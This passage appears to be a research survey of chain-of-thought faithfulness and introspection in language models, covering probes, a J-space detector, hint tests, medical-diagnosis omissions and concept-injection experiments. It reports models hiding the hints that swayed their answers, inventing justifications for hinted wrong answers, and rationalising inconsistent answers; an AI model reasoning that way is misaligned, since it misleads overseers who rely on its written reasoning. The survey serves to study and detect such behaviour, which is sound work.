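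Moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation were about twice as common in chains where the probe was not confident throughout, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty. But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1, a reconsideration on the easier questions tended to follow such a change, whereas in gpt-oss these moments in the text seemed to come first.

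Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer with when its text states that answer, step by step, in nine models on seven sets of questions. They applied the model's final conversion from states to tokens to each hidden state to get the probability of the correct answer. If that probability was over 30%, they counted the model as committed. On average, commitment matched whether the text had stated the answer in only 61.9% of steps.

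That figure should be interpreted cautiously because the measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong one looks undecided. The measure also counts a step as agreement when the model is uncommitted and the text has not stated the answer. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where chains of thought improved accuracy most, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results on hard questions. But the two studies measure different things, so their results may not conflict.

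### Text written after the answer is readable

When a probe reads an answer early, it predicts what the model will conclude. Even if that prediction is correct, the model may still use the rest of its reasoning, and sometimes it reaches a different answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe's confidence in the wrong answer to a question about the programming language Python was 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, whose syntax differs from that of Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the right answer.

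Cox and colleagues' own results show that a model's written reasoning can override an answer that was readable inside the model from the start. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and writing out the reasoning did little to improve accuracy in most of the models. Yet when the researchers replaced a correct chain of reasoning with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

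Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own summary of the study, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the harder questions, it saved 33% and lost no accuracy. So most of the text after that point didn't affect the score, though some of it did on the easier questions. Goodfire points out that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

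A step can also seem unnecessary because the same information appears elsewhere. Dalton prevented Olmo-3 from attending to sentences in which it had used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". This disrupted the answer little more than hiding a random sentence, presumably because the previous sentence had already stated the carry. Hiding both sentences made the fully trained model change the relevant digit significantly more often than hiding two random ones did. It also disrupted other digits, so losing the carry may not account for the whole effect.

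Li and colleagues tested whether the text of reasoning steps still affects accuracy after the model seems to have committed to an answer. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also observed that the committed answer never changed during such steps, but this is much weaker evidence. They had selected the steps partly because the measure of commitment barely moved, so the observation is close to true by definition.

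### J-space and a detector built on it

Researchers who read an answer from a model's hidden states learn little about the rest of its reasoning. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading hidden states as words. It estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give the formula. If h_{ℓ,t} is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and L is the last layer, then

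J_ℓ = average over t of Σ_{t' ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t'} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a tiny change to a hidden state at layer ℓ would change the last layer's states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a large amount of ordinary text. To read a state, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual conversion from final states to words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that averaging separates a state's general tendency to produce a word from the effects of one context.

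Each word therefore has a direction at each layer, and moving a state in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word. Together these directions form J-space. A state with a strong component in J-space holds something the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case by a different method. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it began the line that ended in that word.

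J-space does not show that a model observes its own states, because a state can be poised to produce a word without representing itself. The lens also replaces the later layers with an averaged linear approximation. Dalton used it on Olmo-3 and found where processing differed between versions of the model, but could not tell from this how the model used the information.

Wang and colleagues used J-space to train a detector of unfaithful reasoning. They fed a model pairs of chains that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They divided each chain into five parts and calculated the difference between the two chains' hidden states for each part and layer. They then looked for the words whose J-space directions were closest to these differences. Words about the question and about checking, such as "context" and "verify", indicated faithful chains, while words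 about explaining or reporting a conclusion tended to indicate unfaithful ones. For a new chain, the detector measures how strongly the hidden states match these words' directions and how the match changes through the chain and across layers. A simple classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the chain is faithful.

The labels came from two collections, BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench. In BonaFide, every prompt contains a misleading hint and every answer follows it, so a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. Expert annotators labelled the chains in FaithCoT-Bench's four sets. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful chains. A detector that classified every chain as unfaithful would score 50%.

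| Set of questions | Unfaithful chains | Using Qwen3-4B | Using Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 889 of 1,016 | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Algebra | 81 of 354 | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Logic | 127 of 400 | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 109 of 389 | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Biomedical questions | 65 of 161 | 64.1% | 62.1% |

The detector averaged 75% and 74%. The best competing methods averaged about 65%, and language models that judged the chains by reading them averaged 58% and 50%. Those judges had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better. Wang and colleagues report the best-scoring combination of measurements for each set, which probably makes the detector look slightly better than it is.

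The detector's reliability is limited by its labels. A chain that acknowledges a hint mentions one influence, but the rest of the chain could still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. The expert annotators agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show they were right. If they judged mainly by reading the chains, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies, since people can't tell from how an explanation reads whether it is faithful.

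The hidden states also mostly come from a model that didn't write the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote the others, but Wang and colleagues read the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as they processed the finished text. A model that processes its own chain after the same prompt reproduces its earlier hidden states, but a different model produces different ones. Except for the chains that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, the detector therefore measures how a chain affects another model that processes it. This may help spot suspicious text, but it doesn't compare the text with the computation that produced it.

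## Influences that the reasoning does not mention

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer. If they add a hint to the prompt and the answer changes to match it, they know at least one cause, and they can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The reasoning often doesn't mention it. People disagree about whether a chain of thought that omits such a cause is unfaithful or only incomplete.

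### The hint test

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its experiments. Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed reasoning to support that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

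Later studies mostly put the hint into words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first had each model answer a question without a hint. Suppose it answered B. Young then asked again, adding that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, which was wrong. If the model now answered C, Young kept the case, because the hint had apparently changed the answer. If it still answered B, or switched to D, he dropped the case. A classifier then checked whether the reasoning in the remaining cases acknowledged the hint:

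disclosure rate = (kept cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all kept cases)

An answer can also move to C by chance, because the program picks tokens partly at random. Young turned this randomness off, but Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter one early token, and the rest of the chain may then change too. They argue that researchers can measure a hint's influence by comparing many chains, but can't tell from that comparison whether the hint influenced any particular one.

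### How often models mention the hint

The best-known figures come from a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, summarised in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, hints about the answers to questions. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

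Chen and colleagues also trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. Claude did mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

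Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found much higher rates of acknowledgment. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases he kept. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. For DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, Young found 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his classifier accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

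The choice of classifier alone can greatly change how often a study finds acknowledgments. Young's main classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method searched for phrases such as "professor said" and passed only the chains without a match to three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgment.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three models |
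|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A chain of thought may mention the professor's opinion, say that the problem will be worked out independently, and then reach the professor's answer. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint might not. The professor hint has the highest rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. Qwen3.5-27B drops from first to seventh among the models. Young describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these results. He compared the methods with each other,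 but not with human labels.

Using a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, the text that users see. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the difference as suppression, although a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, a setup that is unusual in ordinary use. Anthropic adds that the models did not need a chain of thought to answer its questions, and that on harder tasks a model might have to mention its real reasons.

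### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Explaining what is wrong with a chain of thought that omits a hint requires knowing what a faithful one would contain. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness. In their example, a model is given a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm and works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

The *causal relevance* condition applies to each step. If replacing a step with its opposite would give the same answer, the step is irrelevant and doesn't belong in the explanation. For example, if the model would still answer 30 after someone changed the third side to 16, the line about the third side would fail this condition.

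*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion must come from the reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false statement "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model works out the third side correctly, copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, and answers 32. The earlier steps are all correct, but they don't explain why the model answered 32.

*Completeness* means that the explanation includes every critical cause of the conclusion, though not necessarily every internal computation. The model that copied 32 fails this condition too, because its chain omits the false statement in the prompt, which was a critical cause.

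*Soundness* means that the reasoning follows appropriate standards, such as those of logic. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but this is inconsistent with their claim that the four conditions are jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, a model that made an arithmetic mistake, wrote it down and used it to reach its answer would count as unfaithful, even though its text accurately showed what it had done.

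None of the conditions requires introspective access. Relevance and dependence both concern whether the answer depends on the text, which researchers can test by editing the chain. Hint studies mainly test completeness, which editing can't establish because a chain may omit an influence on the answer even when every line it contains affects the answer.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

In a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint studies confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain of thought has to leave things out because it is a single sequence of text, while the model's computation takes place in many components at once. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe the rest of the computation accurately.

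Researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the chains that failed. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one hint. In a larger model, the highest figure was 72%. They also used Tutek and colleagues' method of erasing a reasoning step's content from the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, this reclassified at least half of the chains as faithful for every question set and hint. They could apply this method only where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain.

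These results are consistent with the hint studies, because a chain can pass both the dots test and the erasure test while omitting the reason the answer changed. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the reclassified chains show signs of relevance or dependence but lack completeness.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models omit hints for lack of room. Making a model write longer chains is unreliable, so they sampled many chains for each question. Of the n chains that ended on the hinted answer, c mentioned the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the estimated probability that at least one of k chains mentions it:

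faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The paper argues that if the omissions are due to compression, some of the additional chains should mention the hint, whereas truly unfaithful chains should still omit it. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b came close to 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra chains made little difference for any of these three models. For the larger reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, extra chains raised the measure with all three hints.

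However, faithful@k rises with k if a model ever mentions the hint. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A model could therefore score almost 90% even though someone who reads one of its chains has only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions occurred at random, the measure should grow similarly for every hint, perhaps from different starting points. But if a chain mentions the hint only 0.2% of the time, the measure reaches only about 3% at k = 16, which would look almost flat. Different fixed rates for different hints could therefore produce curves like theirs. Anthropic found that chains that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, which also counts against the explanation that chains omit hints for lack of room.

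Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the chains it labelled as mentioning the hint did so, and it found 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and erasure tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They do not report a similar check for faithful@k.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* raises a broader objection that does not depend on these measurements. It argues that an important decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People are not aware of all the factors behind their own decisions, and even those they know about might take too many words to list. Nobody expects a person's explanation to include every factor, so the essay challenges the expectation that a model's should.

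But some omissions matter more than others. A referee who explains a penalty can leave out the crowd noise, but not that one of the teams paid him. Hint studies try to select influences of the second kind by keeping only cases where the model's answer changed to the one the hint suggested. Bürger and colleagues similarly describe a good chain of thought as an abstraction that needs to include only the "key" factors, though they admit that this notion is vague.

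Barez and colleagues also distinguish kinds of omission. They call a chain of thought "actively misleading" if it argues for an answer that came from a hint, but "lossy, not false" if it leaves out a shortcut the model used. Their example of the second kind is Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59, which doesn't quite fit, because Haiku also falsely claimed to have carried a 1.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain need not describe every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. Part of their remaining disagreement is over what "faithful" means. If a faithful explanation must include every critical cause, a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful because it is incomplete. If what the chain states only has to match the computation, the same chain could be faithful despite the omission.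 Under either definition, a reader who takes the stated reasons as the whole explanation will be wrong about why the model chose that answer.

### A diagnosis that needed its chain of thought

Many hint studies use questions that a model can answer without a chain of thought. The model may therefore settle on the hinted answer immediately and write the chain to justify it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this explained why chains omitted the hint, and that chains would reveal more when a model needed them to reach its answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this argument on a harder task.

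Researchers had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 details, including age, sex, medication and laboratory results. For each patient, they measured how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with all the details in the prompt, and how often it did so without the sentence containing one detail. They used up to 2,000 reasoning chains for each version of the prompt, half to select the cases and half to measure the result.

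To test whether the chain was necessary, the researchers made the model answer immediately by starting its reply with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability it assigned to the correct diagnosis. They counted the chain as necessary only if this probability was below 1%; random guessing would give 10%. In those cases, the model couldn't have had the diagnosis ready before it began to write. Like deleting a chain, this test doesn't show whether the model needed the words or only the extra forward passes.

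They estimated a detail's influence with

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where p_with and p_without are the rates of correct diagnosis with and without the detail. In an example with invented numbers, a model is right 50% of the time when the prompt states the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. R is then 10/50, so the patient's sex influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. The true share could be higher. If a model always relies on a certain blood test but could get half the diagnoses right without it, R is only 50%, although the test influenced every diagnosis.

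A chain of reasoning that reports its key influences should name a patient detail if it was one of them. R. Bürger and colleagues used another model to label each chain as leaving out the detail, merely mentioning it, or using it in the reasoning. They counted only the last, because models often copy out all the patient's details at the start and then ignore some of them. The labels agreed with the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of 498 checks.

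On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which the chain was necessary. An entry for "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either detail in their reasoning. Bürger and colleagues found similar omissions for sex and age in a second medical task with 48 possible diseases.

The researchers compared prompts that stated the patient's sex with prompts that omitted it, not men with women, so the result doesn't show that the model treated the sexes unfairly. The result depends on the assumption that a detail with a clear effect on the diagnosis is a key factor. To support this assumption, they used only cases where the detail changed the rate of correct diagnosis by more than 8 percentage points, and they required several such cases before reporting a result. A detail that isn't a key factor could still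 have such an effect if it repeatedly changed the outcome of close decisions. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters.

### Whether the influence needed the chain too

A model can need its written reasoning to reach a diagnosis even when the patient's sex influences that diagnosis without passing through the reasoning. For instance, the model might need to write out the conversion of laboratory results into familiar units, then take sex into account in a single forward pass when it answers.

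Bürger and colleagues tested for this in one of the ten conditions. They took chains that the model had written without the detail and forced an answer at 20 points along each one to find the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point, they put the detail back into the prompt but left the chain's words and stored hidden states unchanged. If the model could apply the detail at the last moment, the answer should have changed about as much as in the main experiment.

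Freezing the chain's words and hidden states reduced the effect to about 7% of its original size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore acts while the model is writing the chain. Because the researchers froze both together, they can't tell whether the detail changed what the model wrote or only what it computed as it wrote.

They suggest three explanations for why the detail goes unmentioned. The detail might slightly bias many steps towards one diagnosis. The model might use it without stating it, for example by comparing a laboratory result with the normal range for women. Or the model might reason about it internally and write about something else. The second explanation is fairly innocent, since a doctor might do the same. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

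### How a cue can shape the steps

A cue can influence a model's stated reasoning without appearing in it, because the model computes each token from everything before it, including the cue. At every point, the cue can change which continuations are likely. It might lead the model to recall one fact rather than another, or to stop checking an option sooner.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found patterns of this kind without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, ten times each. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model consistently favoured the same answer to both questions and that answer matched its general preference on similar questions. They found that 16.3% of pairs were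 unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

The models often reached the same answer to both questions by changing the facts. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different release dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran* depending on which way round the question compared it with another film. In other cases, a model changed its standard, using the area of the city proper to argue that a city was smaller and a larger measurement to argue that it was not. Each argument can look reasonable on its own. The wording of the question apparently led to the choice of measurement, but the model did not mention this influence in either argument.

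Arcuschin and colleagues think the models usually chose an answer first and then wrote reasons for it. They found that the models' hidden states partly encoded the preference before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that the wording may instead have affected which facts the model recalled, and that those facts may then have led to the answer. If so, the model reasoned from the facts it wrote down rather than inventing reasons for a conclusion it had already reached, but the chain doesn't show why it wrote those facts and not others.

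Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiment shows more directly that a chain of thought can carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. After seeing a professor's opinion, the models wrote some chains that didn't mention it. These chains made the professor's answer more likely even without the opinion in the prompt. They also made the other answers less likely, perhaps because they left out reasoning that would have supported the model's original choice.

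The researchers also looked for traces of the hint inside the models. They converted hidden states into words and found places where "Stanford" or "professor" was among the five most likely words, although neither appeared in the chain. These places were often near the word "answer", near transitions such as "however", or at the beginning of a numbered step. This suggests that information about the hint remains active where the argument changes direction, but it doesn't show that this information changed the argument.

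In the mediation experiment, the professor's opinion changed the chain of thought, and the chain changed the answer, but the chain didn't mention the opinion. Bürger and colleagues' experiment shows that a chain can omit an influence even when the model needs the chain to reach its answer. Someone could test whether the chain carried the influence there too by taking chains written with the patient's sex in the prompt and placing them after the same case with the sex left out.

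To mention such an influence, a model would need some information about what had affected its writing. It might detect the influence in its own hidden states, or it might reread the prompt and infer that the professor's opinion had probably made a difference. An outside reader with the same prompt could make that inference just as well.

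## Experiments on whether models can report their own computation

To test for introspective access, researchers have to ask a model about something it couldn't infer from the prompt. They can give an outsider the same information and see whether the model does better, or change something inside the model and see whether it reports the change.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. In one task, a model had to predict, without a chain of thought, whether it would give an odd or an even number if asked to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The researchers then gave it the sequence in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the whole answer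 could simply have continued the sequence.

Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour little or no better than always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000.

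In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's behaviour. On questions it now answered differently, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

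Binder and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism, which they call self-simulation. Suppose someone asks a model for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". The model could internally arrive at "Fuji", as it would when continuing the sentence, and then read off the "u". A different model can't reliably predict the first model's answer this way, because it might continue with another mountain.

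Self-simulation would give the model an advantage, but Singh and colleagues don't count it as introspection, because the model only does the original task and uses the result. The result doesn't show why the model arrived at "Fuji". Binder and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could get the same information by giving the model the sentence to continue.

The failures fit this explanation. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Producing such texts takes many forward passes, so a model could hardly simulate them in one. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This test is the closest in the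 study to the hint tests, because both concern what can sway an answer.

A model may also predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with close relatives as well as with very different models. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training had started. For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, usually identical except for one word, they measured each model's preference directly:

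ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

P is the probability the model gives to a sentence, so a positive difference means the model is more likely to write S₁ than the other sentence. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its replies should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

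More similar models tended to agree more, but after accounting for similarity, the researchers found no extra agreement between a model's replies and its own probabilities. The same was true when models judged which word should come next, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on. The models usually judged grammar correctly, so they understood the questions. Their replies apparently relied on knowledge of English that any similar model would have.

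These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' findings. But it does show that their comparison lacked a model very similar to Llama. Such a model would presumably also have arrived at "Fuji", and much of Llama's advantage might then have disappeared.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Predicting an answer is less useful than knowing what led to it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how heavily they weighed different considerations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

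score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value for it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. In an example with invented numbers and only two attributes, Macbeth gives quiet a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40. A condo that scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for size gets 72 − 20 = 52. Macbeth prefers it to a condo that scores 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for size, which gets 40 − 4 = 36.

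The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. They couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which were close to the intended ones. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

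In a second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they hadn't trained any preferences. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
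|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models in the first row had not learned the characters' preferences, and their results confirm that guessing doesn't work. Training in self-report produced a large improvement. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that guesses which cereal Jean Valjean would like can use common sense both to choose and to report.

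Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose quiet condos for Macbeth may also have made it likely to say that Macbeth cares about quiet, without any introspection. Singh and colleagues likewise point out that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring, just as a person can know that they like quiet flats without having observed how they chose their last one.

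Models seem less accurate when researchers haven't trained preferences into them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between drugs, policies or pieces of software with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The models also named the attribute that mattered most to their choice. The researchers used each model's other choices to estimate how much it valued each attribute. These estimates predicted 80.4% of new choices, but models named the attribute that mattered most according to the estimates only 61% of the time.

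The models hardly ever named an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reasons were not arbitrary. Reasoning before answering improved the match between the named and estimated attributes for three of the four model families on all three subjects. The match got worse for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict. However, the estimated attribute is reconstructed with a simple formula, so some of the mismatches may come from the formula.

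### Labels taken from hidden states

Other researchers have asked models to report on hidden states directly. Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. Each description had one of two labels, computed from the model's hidden states. After seeing enough labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection.

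The model may have been able to guess the labels without using its hidden states, even though the labels came from them. Many of the labels closely followed whether an action was morally wrong, which the model could judge from the description. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before building the probe. The probe's output was still an exact function of the hidden states, so a model with access to those states could in principle have predicted it, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

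In another version of the experiment, the labels followed the direction in which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the model's representation of the words before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions. Similar classifiers did equally well in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they had stored a fact that the prompt contradicted. For Gemma-3-27B, classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the strength of the stored fact correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model.

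### Injected concepts

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a hidden state in a way that leaves no trace in the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread". He subtracted the average state for other words, which left a pattern v for bread. He then added the pattern to the hidden states h at one layer while the model answered a different question:

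h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the injection strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials per model without an injection, neither it nor any other released Claude model reported a thought. Models that had not gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also gave many false alarms.

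Lindsey tested two other possible explanations for the reported detections. First, an injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Second, an injection might make the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about a concept of its choice. This let it mention the concept without claiming a detection, but the detection rate was still 18%.

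The failures are also informative. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, the model wrote that it detected no thought, used the word anyway, remarked that this was odd, and then reported the injection. This second case resembles a person learning what is on their mind from what they have just said. Lindsey also cautions that the model may have invented much of the detail in its successful reports, such as the description of a thought as intense.

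Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report how its text came about. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for bread before that point in the conversation, it more often accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier hidden states when it judges whether it intended a word. But it had not chosen the word in either case, so injecting the pattern was enough to make it falsely claim the word as its own.

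### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm on ordinary trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for reporting a thought and 13% for naming the right concept.

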